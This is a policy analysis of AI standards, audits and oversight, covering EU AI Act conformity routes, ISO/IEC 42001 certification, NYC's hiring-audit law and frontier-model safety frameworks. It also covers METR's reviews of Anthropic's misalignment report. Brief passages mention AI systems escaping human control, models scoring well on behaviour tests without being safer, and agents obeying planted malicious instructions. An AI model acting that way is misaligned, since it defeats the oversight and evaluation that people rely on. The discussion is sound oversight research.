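The Commission stressed that any stakeholder can comment during the public enquiry, and EN 18286 received 1,288 comments. But if the working group had already changed "shall" to "should", the applicant would see only "should" in the enquiry draft. She could still object, but she would not know that the group had considered a stricter rule or why it had rejected it. Earlier publication would give her a better chance to argue. It could also increase the influence of large companies, which can pay staff to read every draft, unless other groups have the money to respond.

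An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a case in which people from seven countries turned out to have the same manager. A list of employers would have exposed this, but it would not show what those people argued for. Minutes that recorded arguments without names would not show who made them. To judge whether a company had steered a text towards its own interests, the applicant would need the list, the minutes and the names of the consultants' clients.

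The finished standard is the most important document for a legal challenge. The applicant's lawyer could use it to check whether the provider met it as claimed, or to argue that the standard falls short of the AI Act. Drafting records could help explain a weak clause, but the committee's conduct would matter less than whether the text satisfies the Act, which would be the main legal issue.

Dutch anti-smoking campaigners brought a comparable challenge to EU law's use of ISO methods for measuring tar and nicotine in cigarettes. They argued that the methods understated what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that a testing machine leaves open. In 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the law's use of the methods. But it held that they could not bind the general public, because the EU had not published them in the Official Journal, though they could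 bind tobacco companies, which had access to the texts through their national standards bodies.

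## Who checks compliance, and what a certificate proves

A rejected job applicant with a free copy of a standard can see what the maker of the hiring software had to do, but not whether the maker did it. Someone with access to the maker's records and software has to check. That person often works for the maker, or for a firm that the maker chose and pays.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

Conformity assessment means checking whether a system or organisation meets stated requirements. A company can assess itself or hire an outside firm, called a certification body, to audit it and issue a certificate. An accreditation body may check that the certification body is competent and impartial. Only a public authority can force a company to withdraw a product.

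| Check | Who does it | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company's own staff | The company | The company |
| Voluntary certification | A certification body, such as BSI or LRQA | The company | The company |
| Outside assessment under the AI Act | A notified body, which an EU member state has designated | Usually the company, from those designated | The company |
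| Accreditation | A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain | The government recognises one for the country | The certification body, through fees |
| Public supervision | A regulator | The law | Mostly taxpayers |

A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. The best evidence of how much this affects audits comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were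 about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Repeating the measurements worked because emissions have a correct value, but an accreditation body cannot use that method to check whether a company "adequately" manages the risks of its AI.

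### The AI Act's routes for high-risk systems

Most providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will assess their own compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers must follow a procedure called internal control, in which no notified body takes part, for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. These include hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring.

The company that sells exam-marking software would check its own quality management system against Article 17. It would compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirm that its design process and monitoring plan matched that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Before the software went on sale, nobody outside the company would have to consider whether 80% accuracy for Vietnamese speakers was good enough.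 If a regulator later found a breach, the company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

EU legislators justified this partly by outside certifiers' limited experience with AI. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. However, notified bodies have little reason to hire experts in exam scoring while no law requires exam software to undergo outside assessment.

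AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often involves a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires the assessor to examine the provider's quality management system under the AI Act as well as the product, and the Act's rules on periodic audits apply afterwards. Notified bodies that already work under a product law have 18 months, until January 2028, to apply for designation under the AI Act.

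### When a standard decides whether an outsider looks

Whether the provider of a biometric system can assess its own compliance depends on standards. Point 1 of Annex III covers remote identification of people, sorting people by sensitive characteristics and recognising emotions. If a provider of such a system has applied harmonised standards for the Act's requirements, it can choose between internal control (self-assessment) and a notified body (an outside assessor). If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.

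Suppose a company sells software that identifies faces in a crowd. If the rules applied today, it would need a notified body to assess the software, because the Commission has not yet cited standards on risk, data, accuracy and the Act's other requirements for systems. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, not these requirements. Once JTC 21 has finished the remaining standards and the Commission has cited them, the company can apply them and assess its own software.

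The usual argument for such a rule is that a precise standard leaves little for an outsider to judge. This works for a noise limit, since anyone with a microphone can repeat the test, but it works badly for prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, which lets each provider set its own level of acceptable risk. If the Commission cited the standard in that form, the company could decide how many innocent people its software may wrongly identify, test the software against that figure and declare that it had passed, all without needing an outsider's approval.

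JTC 21 therefore influences both what these companies must do and how closely anyone examines them. A biometrics company with an engineer on the committee gains from a complete but flexible set of standards. The Commission can prevent the worst outcome by attaching a restriction when it cites a standard, because the provider then needs a notified body for the restricted part.

When a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities goes through outside assessment, a public regulator carries it out instead of a private firm. But the provider can still assess its own system on the same terms as for other biometric systems, so a provider that has applied the standards could sell facial recognition to the police without any outside assessment under the Act.

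Some product laws similarly let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

### What an auditor looks at for ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies will seek a voluntary certificate whatever the law requires, because customers ask for one. The main one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not satisfy Article 17. The standard requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

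An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving users information about the system. Each organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others.

Certifiers follow general rules for auditing management systems and additional ones for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of these requirements. In stage 1 of an audit, the auditor reviews the client's documents to see how the management system is designed and decides whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the client does what its documents describe. The certifier returns for a smaller audit in each of the next two years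 and a fuller one in the third.

The time available for an audit depends largely on how many of the client's people work on AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, gives 8.5 auditor days for an AI producer with 26 to 45 people working on AI, and 13 days for one with 126 to 175. A team of auditors can split this time between them. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a visit, usually two days long, in which the auditor discusses business strategy with top management and looks at the effects and life cycle of the client's AI systems.

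In that time, auditors can examine only a sample. They interview staff, watch them work and read records, and must tell the client that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain. Suppose the exam company updated its software 200 times in a year and skipped its own bias test for ten of them. An auditor who picks ten updates at random has a 59% chance of missing all ten failures. If she finds one, she must record it and the specific requirement it breaches, and the company must identify the cause and correct it.

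### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 deals with several obvious ways an audit could go wrong. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, since it would then be auditing its own advice. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". It may not outsource the work, and the people who did the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

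Each auditor needs education equivalent to a degree, four years' work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. Auditors also need recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. One year is short for a field that changes so quickly, although the team as a whole must understand the kind of AI under review. Team leaders normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had any such experience when the standard came out, so three information-security audits can count instead for up to two years.

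BSI presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a response to the shortage of qualified auditors and to doubts about independence, which arise because AI developers supply many of the assurance services sold in Britain. BSI has an interest in the standard, because it convened the British experts who worked on it and sells certification.

The auditor's access to the AI itself is negotiable. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any information as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot do an adequate audit without that information, it must refuse to proceed. But an auditor can often check that a bias-testing procedure exists, and that staff followed it, without running the model.

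SC 42, the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, also wrote ISO/IEC 42006. The companies on the committee have therefore helped decide what their future auditors will look for, what those auditors must know, and how long an audit must take.

### What the certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that, on the evidence sampled, an organisation had a management system that met ISO/IEC 42001 and generally followed it. Suppose the exam company tests its software, finds the gap for Vietnamese speakers, and records that managers discussed it and accepted it for commercial reasons. An auditor could object if the company had ignored its own risk criteria or made no serious assessment of the harm. But if the company had followed a defensible procedure, she could recommend a certificate even though the software still marked those candidates unfairly.

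ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. Under the general rules, auditors consider whether the management system can help the client meet its legal duties, but a note states that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The certificate covers only the activities in its scope, so a company could obtain a certificate that covers its exam software but not its hiring software.

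Certifying the software itself would require a separate scheme, with requirements for the product and tests of those requirements. ISO notes that such a scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. For example, the product certifier could accept that the company controls its data properly and focus on testing the marks.

The certificate still has some value. A company that must keep records of complaints and show them to an outsider every year will find it harder to claim it knew nothing about a problem. A student who suspects unfair marking can ask the certifier whether the certificate is valid and what it covers. She can also complain, and the certifier must then consider whether the company's management system is working. But the audit report is confidential, and the certifier consults the company before deciding whether to publish the outcome of a complaint.

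### The breast implants that passed

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, is a notorious example of the limits of auditing a management system. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

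The implants carried the CE mark, and PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. The firm's task was to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design documents and make periodic visits. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's purchase records could have shown that it bought too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it made.

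Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical devices directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The Court accepted that the directive was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether they could claim damages from a notified body.

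National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in 2020 it held in another PIP case that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and the highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, an appeal court in Paris found that the firm had been negligent. For more than a decade, women with the same implants could not know whether the firm that had approved the factory's quality system owed them anything.

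EU legislators reacted by requiring notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. Under the AI Act, a notified body has stronger powers than those TÜV Rheinland used. It can examine training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. It may test the system again at later periodic audits but does not have to.

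That discretion matters because a company can replace a model more easily than PIP replaced its gel. A test in March is weak evidence about software that the company changed in April, unless the assessor can confirm that customers are using the version she tested. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the provider will usually be the first to decide whether a change is substantial.

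An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier is more like TÜV Rheinland than like this stronger kind of assessor. It normally announces its visits and examines procedures and records. ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to have insurance or similar cover, in proportion to its clients' turnover, for losses arising from breaches of organisational duties during certification. The requirement expressly excludes product liability.

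### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City tried to make companies test the software itself. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group with that of the most-selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

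The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.60, as in the earlier example, must publish that number but can keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, uses the law as its case study. It finds that the city's rules leave it to the auditor, or a future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

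Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and an employer can say that its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than any other factor. Only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which cites earlier research for the figure.

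In the best-known study of the early results, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Their study is strong evidence that the law produced little public information in its first months, but it cannot show how many employers were violating it.

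In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. His auditors had better access than the students and came closer to measuring violations. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody had proved those cases, but the difference is too large to blame on a few borderline judgements.

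The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists. A press release republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) also says the agency had particular difficulty finding violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

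Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would help, but the maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so fines can add up, but only if the agency discovers the tool. An employer with a poor ratio may prefer to risk those fines rather than publish figures that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination case.

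A clearer standard on measuring bias would solve only part of New York's problem. It could specify which data auditors should use and how they should treat small groups, so that their ratios were comparable. The city would still have to find out which employers use the software, and legislators would have to decide whether any ratio is too low.

### Britain's plan for better checkers

The UK government chose in September 2025 to concentrate on the people who do the checking. Buyers of AI assurance could not easily judge its quality, and the roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The government compared three ways to improve the market:

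- **Professional certification or registration** would show that an individual has the skills to assure AI.
- **Process certification** would give a quality mark to a method, such as a particular way of auditing for bias.
- **Accreditation** would confirm that a firm is competent to provide an assurance service.

It put professional certification first because it thought the market too immature for the alternatives. Good practice in testing AI is still developing, so a quality mark for one method could suggest a consensus that does not exist and discourage firms from improving the method. Such marks can also be slow and expensive to obtain. In cybersecurity, approval under a well-known international scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. Accreditation was difficult because there were too few standards to accredit anyone against.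 UKAS was only piloting accreditation for firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001.

Training auditors depends less on finished technical standards, because they can learn statistics, law and interviewing now and apply better tests when they appear. The government still thought it was too early to make AI assurance a regulated profession like medicine or law. It planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information auditors need from clients. It also set aside £11 million for new ways of assuring AI, particularly the most capable systems.

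The order is sensible, but professional certification addresses incompetent auditors better than it addresses missing criteria. The two auditors who disagreed about the welding software could both be qualified. A voluntary code also does little to help an auditor whose employer fears losing a client. Accountants face the same pressure, but their professional bodies can expel them.

The government has since set up the AI Assurance Consortium to do this work. *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, describes the consortium's task as developing the professional infrastructure for the sector. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology trade association techUK, BCS leads on professionalisation, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute work on measurement.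 techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. UKAS reports that it is still developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

The division of work raises the same concern about industry's influence as JTC 21 does, because companies that will buy assurance can advise on what assurers should know and what information clients should give them. The roadmap notes that different services need different access, from documents alone to a model's inner workings. If the consortium's guidelines treat documents as enough for a bias audit, even a highly skilled auditor will have to trust the company's test results.

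## Standards for the most capable AI models

Britain's plan depends on technical standards for AI maturing while auditors are in training. Standards for the most capable models, often called frontier models, could take much longer to mature. Companies are releasing these models although no standards body has published an agreed test of whether one is safe enough to release.

### Why committees struggle with frontier models

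Experts often have no agreed way to measure the risks of frontier models, whereas auditors of hiring software know how to calculate the ratios they use, even if they disagree about which one matters. One feared risk is loss of control, in which an AI system undermines or escapes human attempts to direct it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try this. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature. If a committee standardised a test of this kind, a developer could truthfully claim to meet the standard without anyone having learned much about the danger.

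Tests also become outdated quickly. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026 covering the previous six months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate AI research had "saturated", meaning that models now score too highly for the tests to tell them apart. The ISO draft on logging, a much more settled subject, was still unfinished in July 2026, more than six months after it was registered.

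The people who know most about these models work for a few companies and cannot tell a committee everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. An engineer from Anthropic would be reluctant to present such evidence to a working group that included engineers from Google. National bodies would then have to vote on a test without seeing how it had performed.

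### How the EU wrote a code instead

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every provider must document its models and have a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

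The EU used a code of practice for these models rather than wait for CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They started in autumn 2024, issued three drafts and published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late. By comparison, EN 18286 took a year to get from public enquiry to citation alone.

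The experts could move faster partly because they did not need consensus. Companies, academics, copyright holders and campaigners commented on the drafts, but none had a vote. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

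The safety and security chapter requires a developer to have a written framework for managing severe risks. The developer must examine at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. For biological weapons, one tier might be that the model gives an amateur about as much help as an expert could. The developer tests the model, adds safeguards, and allows a margin for error in the tests. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not release the model.

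The developer must send its results and reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer must also assign four jobs internally, which the code calls risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of that one commitment, came out more than a year after the code. It includes a detailed checklist, so the code evidently left companies with a good deal to work out.

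Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, as it would under prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. The important difference is that the AI Office receives the developer's reasons even if it does not suspect a breach.

### What signing changes

A company that signs the code takes on no new legal duties, because the code only describes ways of meeting duties that the Act already imposes. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the code's stated purpose as helping providers comply with their obligations "without creating new ones". But the European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. A company that does not sign must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Under the Act, the Commission can fine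 a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026 for new models and a year later for models already on the market when the rules took effect.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta refused to sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported when the first signatories were announced. The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. All these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer these models in the EU.

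Under Article 55 of the Act, providers can rely on a code to show compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Complying with a harmonised standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which following the code does not. The Act does not specify what would happen to companies that had built their procedures around the code, though a standard covering only cybersecurity would presumably leave the code in use for everything else. The AI Office is supposed to encourage revisions of the code as standards emerge, so the code and the standards could converge.

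A standard would also change who decides. The independent experts could reject a company's comment, but a JTC 21 working group would need agreement among experts who may include that company's employees. National bodies would then vote on the result. Companies would therefore have a reason to ask for a standard if they found the code too strict, and to delay one if they liked it.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which already gives them some influence over how it interprets the code. People outside the industry have other ways to exert influence. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that in June the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise on general-purpose models. It also appointed the 174 members of the Act's advisory forum, which covers standardisation among other subjects.

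### Who could talk to the drafters

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, appeared before the experts finished the code. It found that model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that the organisations were not sent the promised minutes.

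These organisations could join larger meetings, but had to submit questions beforehand through an app where other participants voted on them. Officials usually considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves and could react to a speaker only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

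The most specific complaint concerns discrimination. The second draft required providers to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. Discrimination is not among the four risks that the final code requires every signatory to examine.

This is better evidence of influence than anyone has published about JTC 21, because it includes the request and the text before and after. It doesn't prove capture, because the companies had a reasonable legal argument. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a crude hiring program can discriminate. The experts may have changed the text because they found this argument convincing. But a very widely used model could spread the same bias to thousands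 of employers at once, which is a good reason to check such models for it.

The Commission had not replied to Corporate Europe Observatory's request for comment by publication. Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but this mattered little because developers had their own meetings. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave a more balanced defence, saying the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

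Companies could also refuse to sign the code, which gave them leverage they lack on a standards committee. The experts did not need the companies' votes, but the Commission wanted their signatures because a voluntary code looks like a failure if the largest developers reject it. Meta and Google both suggested during the drafting that they might. One civil society representative told the investigators that without those signatures the code would be "a massive waste of resources".

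### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

Developers had begun writing their own safety frameworks before the EU had a code. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and describe what the company will do when a model gets close to one. OpenAI's framework was at issue in the early dispute over SB 53.

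A company can revise its framework much faster than a committee can revise a standard, which is useful when tests stop working but also lets the company revise promises that have become hard to keep. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Calvin also criticised a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

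Amodei has a point about flexibility, because a promise tied to a test that no longer measures anything protects nobody. But the company decides when it needs that flexibility, and its competitors and shareholders have a stake in that decision. The separate framework matters because SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable, so a company with two documents can put its ambitious aims in one and its legal commitments in the other.

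These companies compare methods through the **Frontier Model Forum**, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum is funded by its members, who have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It publishes reports on how to write safety frameworks and test for dangerous capabilities. Unlike ISO or CEN, it has no national delegations and holds no public enquiry, so outsiders have no formal way to object to its advice. That advice may still spread beyond the membership, because large developers in California have to describe how they approach "industry-consensus best practices", and a report endorsed by six of the richest AI companies is an obvious candidate.

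### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the estimate with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic itself chose the categories, the claims and the evidence.

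METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of this part of the report on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

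A review that reported only agreement with Anthropic's rating would have left out the most useful finding. If the risk is low because the models have limited capability, a more capable model could raise it even if Anthropic follows all its current procedures. Reviewers can therefore do more than check a company against its own criterion, as long as they are free to criticise the criterion and the argument for it. But they cannot decide for the public that a "low" risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Anthropic made that decision when it kept using and selling the models.

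METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and a reviewer who checks only the current version will record no failure.

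The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, using figures available only in the private version.

Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

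Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that its staff have close social ties to the companies, which METR acknowledges, and that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The October and November reviews suggest that METR is willing to publish awkward conclusions, but it had no authority to make Anthropic change anything.

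A partial remedy is to let the evaluator choose the question. In a pilot exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Readers can use an assessment like this to compare companies, which they can't do with a report on one company's own terms. However, all four companies had to agree to take part.

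### NIST and standards for AI agents

NIST has no power to approve or block a frontier model, but its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests such models. In autumn 2025, for example, CAISI tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing code with little supervision. Agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them.

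NIST's standards work on advanced AI now centres on agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, has three parts. NIST writes voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies. It works with developers on open protocols that let agents communicate. It also researches how to test agents' security and establish their identity. In the spring, it asked for comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation.

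When an AI agent tries to buy an airline ticket, the airline needs to know whom the agent represents and how much it may spend. Companies have a commercial reason to agree on one way of proving this, and engineers can test whether two systems work together, so a consensus process suits this subject much better than it suits loss of control. Choosing a protocol still involves a value judgement, because the protocol also determines how much the airline learns about the customer. Privacy groups therefore have reason to take part, although NIST describes the standards as "industry-led" and lists American technological dominance among the initiative's aims.

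NIST has also been testing a way to reduce the advantage of whoever supplies the first draft of a standard. In a pilot that began in 2025, its staff collect comments from anyone interested, write a preliminary text, or "zero draft", and offer it to a standards body to develop. Subjects include how to document and test a model. A working group can rewrite the text completely, but a company that wants a weaker version at least has to argue for changes to a public document.

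### Should evaluators need a licence?

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers' models for catastrophic risks. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to tell it about an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

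According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators under the draft would not need a licence and could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

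The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports Bullock's prediction. Anthropic's rule about payment would not prevent lenient audits, because an evaluator who receives the same fee whatever the findings may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. A licence alone would not remove that incentive either. Assigning evaluators and paying them from a central pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat, might do more, and neither step requires a licence.

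The best argument against licensing is that nobody knows what to test applicants on. If there are no settled methods for measuring loss of control, an official exam might reward familiarity with methods that will soon be useless. The British government thought it too early to regulate the whole assurance profession for similar reasons. If Gyges is right about METR, strict independence rules could also exclude some of the most knowledgeable people. A government that grants licences can threaten to revoke the licence of an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

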